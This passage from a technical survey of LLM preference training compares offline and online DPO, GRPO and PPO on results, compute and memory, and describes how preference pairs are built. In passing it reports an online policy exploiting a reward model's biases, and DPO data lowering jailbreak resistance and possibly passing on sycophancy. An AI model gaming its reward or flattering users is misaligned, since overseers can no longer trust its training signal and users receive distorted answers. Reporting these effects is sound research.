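for every policy $\pi$. Online reinforcement learning needs this only for the best policy. The first condition is extremely demanding. A policy that always gives one particular answer has to satisfy it too, so every conceivable answer must have a probability of at least $1/C$ in the data. No real dataset comes close, though DPO can of course work well without the guarantee.

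Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the effect of fresh answers from that of the loss. They compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a descendant of PPO that has become standard for training reasoning models. GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of answers $y^1, \dots, y^N$ to the same prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

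$$A(y^i) = r(y^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(y^j)$$

All the runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO paired the best with the worst. The starting model generated all the answers for offline DPO. Online DPO used new answers at every step, while semi-online DPO updated the model that generated them only every few steps. The first three tests in the table cover mathematics. Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user requests.

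| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well in mathematics. In chat, DPO did better on AlpacaEval and GRPO on Arena-Hard. Offline DPO did clearly worse than both, although its pairs were labelled with the same reward and its answers came from the model it then trained. Those pairs were on-policy at the start but became outdated as the model changed. In mathematics, it was enough to update the model that generated the answers every 100 steps, which gave 58.9% on MATH-500, but in chat that interval made training too unstable.

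The offline runs also trained on less varied data. The chat training used 1,000 prompts, and 1,500 steps amount to about 47 passes over them. Offline DPO reused the same pairs on each pass, while the online runs generated new answers. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the number of different answers rather than how recently they were generated, and a larger offline dataset might have narrowed it.

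Lanchantin and colleagues found little sign that the form of the loss matters. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, so that DPO used the whole group as GRPO does, made no substantial difference. Neither did adding the DPO and GRPO losses together. DPO wasn't always the more stable method. They report that learning often diverged suddenly, and that changing a constant in the optimiser made this less common.

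The advantage of online training shrinks when the offline pairs contain answers from stronger models. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), some of the 24 models behind the offline pairs were far larger than the 8-billion-parameter model in training. From the same SFT checkpoint, the four ways of running DPO gave these averages:

| Training | Development tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
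| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Both mixed in each step | 55.5 | 53.8 |

The combinations did best, which makes sense if a model can learn something from other models' answers that it can't learn from its own. But on the final SFT checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture, and the team used online DPO alone. For the 70B model after reinforcement learning, offline DPO alone averaged 56.1, slightly ahead of online DPO's 55.5.

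Outside chat, the benefit of online training can depend on how many labels are available. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, with a limited number of calls to a scoring program. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted structure matches a known shape, with 1 as a perfect match. With 100 calls, online and offline DPO scored about the same. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of calls. The test covered only one protein, but used five random seeds.

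Online training can also make results worse if the reward model is unreliable. *CroCo* (2026) used an external reward model to improve EuroLLM-9B on Danish tasks. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. The paper attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases as it keeps training against live scores, whereas offline DPO uses the reward model only once, to build the dataset. This is the theory's case of a misspecified reward, except that here the reward model also harms online DPO.

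Direct comparisons of DPO and GRPO in specialised systems have had mixed results. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write plans for an agent. The agent succeeded 21% of the time with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The gap is small, with 166 instructions unsolved with DPO and 175 with GRPO. The paper suggests that rewards varied too much between instructions to be useful as absolute numbers, while the ranking of two plans for the same instruction stayed meaningful.

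*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) favours GRPO on the narrower question of whether the model's output keeps to a required format. Offline DPO failed at this when beta was low. GRPO gave every badly formatted output a reward of −1, so the model got immediate feedback on formatting errors, whereas DPO supervised only the outputs in its preference pairs.

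Model size may also matter. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), online reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters but better than every other method at 1.5 billion. The paper attributes this to the larger model already solving enough problems to give reinforcement learning good answers to learn from.

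## Computing cost, memory and engineering effort

PPO produced slightly better results than DPO but required much more compute. DPO needs less because it leaves out several parts of PPO, including sampling, which accounts for most of the difference in training time.

### Where the savings come from

DPO saves developers the training run for a reward model, the memory and computation for a value model, and the time spent generating answers during training.

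Generating text is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. A model has to run 1,000 times in sequence to write a 1,000-token answer, but it can compute the probability of an existing answer in one run, processing all the tokens in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) separates an algorithm's work, the total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. With PPO and GRPO, the depth of each training step grows with the length of the answer. DPO avoids this growth, so its hardware demands are close to those of SFT.

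Generating text also uses the hardware inefficiently, because the processor must read the model's weights from memory for every new token and then does little arithmetic with them. When Ettinger and colleagues benchmarked sampling for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the GPUs reached only about 1% of their peak arithmetic speed, compared with more than 40% in pretraining.

DPO still needs probabilities from the reference model. Because that model is frozen, a program can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory. For 60,908 pairs, the stored numbers take up about half a megabyte.

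The time saved by storing the reference model's probabilities depends on the number of passes over the data. A training step takes roughly three times the arithmetic of computing an answer's probability, so the reference model accounts for about a quarter of the total if it runs at every step. Storing the probabilities saves about 17% over three passes. It saves nothing over a single pass, but developers can reuse them when they repeat the run with another learning rate or beta.

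Measured times fit this estimate. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct took 4 hours 20 minutes with four A100 GPUs. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, took 3 hours 11 minutes, or 27% less.

### Training times at 13 billion parameters

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO in 9 hours, making three passes over UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs. PPO took about three days to make one pass over the prompts on a size-256 pod of TPUv3s, Google's AI chips, and training the reward model took about 10 more hours.

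The team used pods of size 128 and 256, but the paper doesn't state which size the DPO run used. If every job ran on the larger size, PPO and its reward model together used about nine times as much compute as DPO. If DPO ran on the smaller size, the ratio could be as high as 18.

Sampling took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. The team tried to speed it up by having the model answer more prompts at once, which adds little delay because the model can use each reading of the weights for more answers. The table shows the results, with scores averaged over the same 11 benchmarks as before.

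| Prompts per sampling batch | Answers per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

Larger batches cut PPO's time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered its score by 0.6 points. DPO averaged 61.0 on the same dataset, so the fastest version of PPO lost almost all of its lead and still needed a reward model. The team used the slow version for its main experiments.

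### Memory

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the Adam optimiser's two running averages take 4 each. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight.

At 13 billion parameters, a model in training therefore takes 208 GB of memory and a frozen one 26 GB. The table applies these figures to several methods, assuming all the networks are the same size.

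| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 208 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 234 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 260 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 468 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, almost entirely because of the value model. DPO would need at least three 80 GB GPUs, and PPO at least six.

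These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results kept to compute gradients. Activations take more memory as the text gets longer, and DPO processes both answers in a pair, so long reasoning traces can raise the memory needed well above the figures in the table.

DPO saves memory mostly in comparison with PPO. GRPO has no value model, and Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty for Olmo 3, which removes the need for a reference model. When a program checks the answers, the training side of such a run holds only the policy, as in DPO with stored reference probabilities. However, the run also needs more copies of the policy on other GPUs to generate the answers.

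By the same arithmetic, full training of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB before activations, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* used one 80 GB GPU for each DPO run, and at this size it used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The run took about six hours.

### Keeping PPO stable

PPO also takes more work to get running. Ivison and colleagues found that training occasionally collapsed after the first pass over the prompts, and that updating the model several times on the same batch of answers made training unstable. Developers therefore can't count on reusing answers to save computation on sampling.

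The instability with larger sampling batches came partly from outdated value estimates. The model generated 512 answers per batch but trained on them 64 at a time, so it had been updated seven times before it reached the last group. Like most PPO implementations, the team's code also computed the value model's estimates for the whole batch in advance. Recomputing them for each group solved the problem.

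PPO also requires many smaller implementation decisions. Ivison and colleagues, for example, started the value model from the reward model's weights and gave a large negative reward, such as −10, to any answer that reached the length limit. They compared their code with four other open implementations on eight such choices. The five implementations matched on only one, normalising the advantages within each batch. In Xu, Fu and colleagues' tests on introductory programming problems, this normalisation recovered nearly all the performance lost with ordinary PPO.

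DPO's code is simpler, but it can still contain errors that are hard to notice. While preparing *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li discovered that the program never passed the random seed to the component that orders the data. Most of the DPO and SFT runs that were supposed to differ by seed were therefore identical, which hid the real variation between runs.

### Olmo 3's training bill

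Ettinger and colleagues report the time and number of GPUs used for the training stages of their 32-billion-parameter Think model. The table converts these figures into GPU-hours for one run and gives the cost at the paper's rate of $2 per hour for an H100.

| Stage | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 256 | 36 hours | 9,200 | $18,000 |
| DPO | 64 | At most 18 hours | At most 1,150 | $2,300 |
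| First reinforcement learning | 224 | 5 days | 26,900 | $54,000 |
| Extended reinforcement learning | 224 | 21 more days | 112,900 | $226,000 |

The DPO figure is an upper limit because the 18 hours covered a whole sweep of learning rates. The figure for the first reinforcement learning stage is based on the assumption that this stage used the same 224 GPUs as the extension, and at least one of its five days was lost to stability problems. Even so, the extension alone used about 100 times as much compute as a DPO run.

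DPO accounts for a tiny share of the whole project's cost. The model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at the same rate, and pretraining took up about 47 of those days. The cost difference between DPO and reinforcement learning matters much more for a team that starts from someone else's pretrained model. DPO took longer in practice than the table indicates because an unstable cluster stretched the sweep over several days.

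Reinforcement learning also required much more engineering. The part of the system that updated the model spent 75% of its time waiting for new answers. The team estimates that sampling these answers used about 5 times as much computation as training for the 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one.

Much of the engineering went into keeping the GPUs busy. Answers averaged about 14,600 tokens but could reach 32,000, so waiting for the longest answer in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the sampling capacity. The team instead started a new answer as soon as another finished, and updated the model's weights while answers were still in progress. These and other changes made sampling more than three times as fast. A run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days on an early version of the system and 6 days on the newer one, with similar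 results.

### Costs on small models

The ratio of reinforcement learning's computing time to DPO's varies widely in small experiments. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares DPO with a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on grade-school mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO took 0.33 GPU-hours and GRPO took 2.8, about 8 times as much. At 0.5 billion, DPO took 0.07 GPU-hours and GRPO took 6.1, almost 90 times as much.

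The reinforcement learning run took 183 minutes on the smaller model and 84 on the larger one, so model size alone can't explain the times. A ratio from one setup is therefore a poor guide to the ratio in another. The whole study, including around 240 training runs and their evaluation, cost only about $705 at $3 per GPU-hour.

### Building the pairs

Training times exclude the work of producing preference pairs. Each pair requires two answers to a prompt and a judgment of which is better, so much of the sampling that DPO avoids during training has already been done to create the pairs. Li's study generated its own pairs but reports computing use only for training and evaluation.

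Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs for the Olmo 3 Think models and 259,922 for the Instruct models. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers for the Think models, which would total about 2.9 billion tokens if they were about as long as Olmo's own answers in reinforcement learning. The rejected answers took far less compute per token because the model that wrote them is about 50 times smaller. The team didn't use a judge for these pairs because it assumed that the larger model's answer was better. For some of the Instruct pairs, it paid for GPT-4.1 to compare answers from several models.

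Long reasoning also made experiments with the data compute-intensive, so the team first tested mixtures of prompts using short answers, then generated reasoning traces only for the best three.

Developers pay for preference pairs once and can reuse them in any number of runs, whereas reinforcement learning needs new answers for each run. If the pairs are published, other developers can use them without paying to generate them, as Limite 1B's developers did with the Olmo 3 pairs.

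### Sweeping the settings

A single DPO run takes little compute, but most teams do more than one. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, used 8,454 H100-hours to train Qwen3 and Llama models with many combinations of learning rate and beta, and another 3,395 hours (29% of the total) to evaluate the results. They found that the best settings often change with the model's size and the dataset, and that the worst settings left models below their SFT starting point. Few developers need a search as large as this one, but copying another project's values is not a safe substitute for searching.

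A small hyperparameter search can cancel much of DPO's time advantage over PPO. Trying three learning rates with three values of beta takes nine runs, or 81 hours at the 9 hours per run in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. That is about as long as training a reward model and running PPO once. PPO also needs tuning, though, and each attempt takes days.

Short trial runs reduce the compute needed to choose settings. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 20–30% of training was already informative, though it didn't always identify the setting that performed best in the end. Stopping nine runs at 30% and finishing only the best two would take as much compute as 4.1 full runs, instead of nine.

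Evaluating the models takes additional compute, especially when they write long answers. Ettinger and colleagues spent 10% to 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while developing the recipe on their 7-billion-parameter model.

### Online DPO

Online DPO loses the largest saving because it samples new answers during training. It still has no value model, but that may not reduce the time much. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that, on two GPUs, each online batch took 14.1 minutes with PPO and 12.9 with GRPO. Repeated SFT on newly sampled answers, which has a much simpler update, still took 11.8 minutes, only 16% less than PPO. The paper does not report a time for online DPO, but it would probably be similar if the method sampled the same number of answers.

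Online DPO may well need more sampled answers than PPO. PPO can train on one answer per prompt, as it did in Ivison and colleagues' main experiments, but online DPO needs at least two to form a pair. The Apertus 1.5 team sampled and scored 12 answers for every pair it trained on.

Updating the answer-generating model less often simplifies the system. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, updating it every 100 steps was enough for mathematics but not for chat. At that interval, a developer could generate answers in large batches with ordinary software and would rarely need to copy new weights to the generating model. This saves waiting time and engineering effort more than computation, because the number of answers stays the same.

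## Choosing the preference pairs

Public preference datasets differ in who wrote the answers, who judged them and how. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 of them, each time from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 2 13B. The trained models' average scores ranged from 5.3 points below the starting model's to 4.2 above it. In the table, "web" means votes on public posts, and "models" means that language models generated the data.

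| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
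| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Models | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | Models | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Models | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
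| Nectar | Models | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Models | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, separate aspects | Models | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The largest gains were in truthfulness and instruction following. Scores for factual knowledge stayed within a point of each other, so pairs like these don't seem to add new facts.

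Only the Chatbot Arena votes did serious damage. Training on the 2024 votes improved instruction following by 6.5 points but cut safety from 91.8 to 58.1 and coding from 45.1 to 37.7. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the voters generally prefer more toxic answers. But half of the safety score comes from XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses malicious requests while still answering harmless ones that resemble them, so the score could also have fallen because voters disliked refusals.

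More pairs from the same source helped a little. DPO averaged 0.3 to 1.1 points higher with the full versions of StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar than with the cut-down versions used in the comparison with PPO. The full versions are about three to eight times as large.

The scoring method may matter too. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each answer an overall score and separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. Choosing pairs by the mean of the separate scores rather than by the overall score raised the average by 0.7 points, with the same prompts and the same pool of answers. That gain is small, since repeating one PPO set-up moved its average by half a point. HelpSteer offers some further support, because its annotators also scored aspects separately and its 9,270 pairs did about as well as HH-RLHF's 158,530.

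### Strong, middling and weak writers

Pairs built from stronger models' answers did not give better results when Ivison and colleagues tested them. They sorted the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers into three groups by GPT-4's scores, then built pairs for 10,000 prompts using answers from one group at a time. The chosen answer was the group's best for that prompt, and the rejected one was a random worse answer. DPO averaged 57.3 with the strong models' answers, 58.1 with the middling models' and 57.5 with the weak models'. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's judgements about which answer is better matter more than the quality of the answers.

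All three scores are well below the full dataset's 61.0. The smaller number of prompts probably explains much of the difference, but pairing models of similar strength may also have narrowed the gap between the two answers in each pair. Two subsets of about 10,000 prompts, each from a single source, drew on all the models and averaged 58.1 and 58.6. Both scores are slightly higher than the three groups' mean of 57.6, though the prompts were different.

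### Learning from the gap between weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two answers can be enough to improve a model, even if neither answer is as good as what the model already writes. They hypothesize that for some pairs, SFT on the chosen answers hurts the model or at best doesn't help, while DPO on the pairs makes the model write better answers than the chosen ones.

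For their first test, they filtered UltraFeedback to remove every answer from a model with a Chatbot Arena rating near or above that of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They then trained two Llama models, both stronger than the models that produced the remaining answers, with either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs.

| Model | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.7 | 18.7 | 57.8 |
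| with SFT | 73.2 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| with DPO | 76.4 | 22.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7 | 24.9 | 63.9 |
| with SFT | 77.9 | 8.9 | 56.1 |
| with DPO | 83.9 | 26.3 | 64.5 |

Training the larger model to imitate the chosen answers lowered its GSM8K score by 5.8 points, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it by 0.2. A gain that small could be noise, but a second experiment produced a much larger one. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which scores 76.0 on GSM8K and is the checkpoint on which the Tülu 3 project ran its own DPO stage. They trained it to prefer answers from Llama 3.2 3B (75.7) to answers from Llama 3.2 1B (44.4). DPO raised its score to 81.5, well above the scores of both models that supplied the answers, while SFT on the weak data lowered it.

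A toy experiment shows how DPO can push a model beyond its training examples. The experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings, and Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1. Preferring three headings to two had taught the model to write more headings rather than exactly three. Nothing in the DPO loss makes the model stop at the level of the chosen answer.

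To build pairs this way at scale, a developer can use a small model's responses as the chosen answers and those of the next smaller model in the same family as the rejected ones, without a judge. Geng and colleagues did this for about 265,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference dataset, whose original pairs were built with much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. The table gives average scores over 11 tests. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 before DPO.

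| Pairs | Model behind the chosen answers | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. On OLMo 2 7B, pairs from the same two Qwen models raised the average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the OLMo project's own data.

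To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers should be, the team made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Gains grew with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the answers of the model being trained, and made little difference beyond that.

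Two of the 21 datasets made the 8-billion-parameter model worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Even the rejected answers were much better than what the 8-billion-parameter model could write, so DPO may have been training it away from good behaviour.

The gap between chosen and rejected responses can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 90.1 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. After DPO on the best Qwen pairs, it averaged 74.7. Qwen 2.5 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version (57.6 against 71.1), which may explain much of the fall. The original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably contributed too. DPO could also pass on other flaws that are more common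 in the larger model, such as agreeing too readily with users.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in logistic regression, a much simpler model that uses a list of weights $\theta$ to sort an input $x$ into one of two classes by the sign of $\langle \theta, x \rangle$. Ideal weights $\theta^*$ determine the correct classes. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, with $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one.

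For each input, the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the updates move the student's weights in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however bad both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own errors. Training improves the student if

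$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v \rangle > 0$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's weights (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that lie at right angles to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second measures how far the teachers' errors line up with the student's. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so this term is usually small. The proof also requires enough dimensions, large batches and a suitable learning rate and number of steps.

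Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies improve the student.

The improvement can be tiny, though. If the errors in this example are exactly at right angles, training to the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would turn its weights towards $v$ and lower its accuracy to about 57%, below both teachers. The theory explains why weak pairs can help at all, but gains of five or six points on language tests probably depend on something it leaves out.

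It also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, which is doubtful because language models may share training data and stylistic habits.

### How Olmo 3 built its pairs

The Olmo 3 team used a much wider gap between models, taking chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. For the Think models, both generated answers with long reasoning mode on. The team filtered the chosen answers by topic and removed those that mentioned other developers' models. It didn't filter the rejected answers, since errors in them could make the contrast more useful.

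The team compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen answers alone, using a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| with more SFT on chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
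| with DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

The additional SFT lowered all ten scores. This is surprising, because Qwen3 32B is far stronger than the model trained to imitate it, and Geng's team had found that SFT helps in that situation. The Olmo team guesses that Qwen's answers were still worse than the reasoning already in Olmo's SFT data.

For the Instruct models, the team first tried updating an older recipe in which one language model judges answers written by many others. Better models wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 judged them, but results did not improve, apparently because nearly all the answers were now good. Results did improve when the team made the rejected answers worse.

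| Pairs | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 dataset | 55.5 |
| Newer writers and judge | 55.4 |
| Same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| Same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

The combination did best, but more than two thirds of its lead over the unjudged pairs came from BBH, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The final dataset also included conversations that differed only in the last answer, and the team limited the length difference within chat pairs.

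Choosing prompts was less intuitive. For example, adding more programming prompts lowered the programming scores. The team chose a mixture by training on nine candidates and comparing the results.

### What a wider gap adds in reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, using mathematics problems. The rejected answers always came from s1-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, while the chosen answers came from models of varying strength. Using stronger models for the chosen answers made little difference to mathematics scores, but science and programming scores rose steadily. The mathematics result resembles the plateau that Geng and colleagues found, and may have occurred because Nemotron-8B was already good at mathematics.

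The team also had a language model rate each answer's reasoning from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. On that quality, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 points when s1-7B wrote the chosen answers to 2.08 when Nemotron-49B did. DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps did as well as or better than DPO on all 16,500. A judge can therefore help select pairs even when the labels are based on model size.

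### Shortcuts in pairs from two models

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, DPO can lower its loss by learning to recognise the writer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong this shortcut can be. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If it appears in a share $p_c$ of one model's answers and $p_r$ of the other's, a guess based on this feature alone identifies the chosen answer with probability

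$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones contain bullet points, guessing from bullet points alone whether an answer was chosen or rejected is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut. It can also be hard to spot. If the larger model uses more bullet points than the smaller one in mathematics but fewer in programming, their overall rates may match even though bullet points still predict which answer was chosen within each subject.

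Drawing both sides from many models makes such differences average out, unless the better models tend to share the feature.

Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models had written the answers and a language model had judged them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from one larger and one smaller model, and repeated this with several pairs of models. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B averaged 38.8 on four tests. DPO on the original data added 4.8 points, while DPO on the replacement datasets lowered the score by 0.1 on average. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with the replacement data.

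During training, the models became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers in the single-pair data than in the original, yet their test scores hardly improved. Length was one possible shortcut, since Qwen3 4B's answers were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. But the OLMo 2 pairs had no length bias and still gave poor results. Formatting was another possible shortcut. A simple classifier that used only the formatting of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text and hash marks, was tested on two of the pairings. It ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time with one pairing and 100% with the other.

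This doesn't prove that formatting caused the poor results, because Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain. The original dataset also had both a judge and more writers. To separate these two effects, the researchers built another dataset from nine models without a judge, using test scores to decide which models were better. The average gain was larger than with single pairs for three of the four trained models, rising from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, for example. The fourth, Mistral 7B, did not benefit. The gains remained well below those from the original data, so the judge probably mattered too.

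These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged datasets using a single pair of models, including on OLMo 2 7B. The two teams used different generators, trained mostly different models and used different versions of the DPO loss, any of which could explain the disagreement. For now, it seems safer to use several generators or to add judged pairs, as the Olmo 3 team did.

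### The model's own answers or someone else's

Most of the pairs described so far are off-policy, meaning that other models wrote the answers. In on-policy pairs, the model in training writes the answers, so the pairs include mistakes it actually makes but can't include an answer it would never write.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training methods on toy problems and in language-model experiments. They distinguished methods by whether they use on-policy sampling and whether they have a negative gradient, which actively lowers the probability of bad answers. PPO has both, standard DPO has only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred answers has neither. Methods with at least one of these features generally did better than those with neither, and combining the two could improve results further.

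Their explanation is that SFT tries to make all the good answers in the data more likely, and so moves probability slowly. On-policy sampling and negative gradients let the model concentrate faster on some of the good answers. How much this matters depends on where the best answers lie:

- If the model already writes them often, SFT on a fixed dataset can be enough.
- If they are rare, on-policy sampling helps, because each round of training makes them more common in the next round's samples.
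- If the dataset's answers are also unlike the model's own, a negative gradient adds a further benefit.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods. Neither the range nor the quality of the answers in the offline data was enough to explain it. Models trained offline were better than models trained online at telling which of two answers was preferable, but worse at writing answers. That fits the single-pair experiments, in which models learned to separate the two answers without getting better at the tests.

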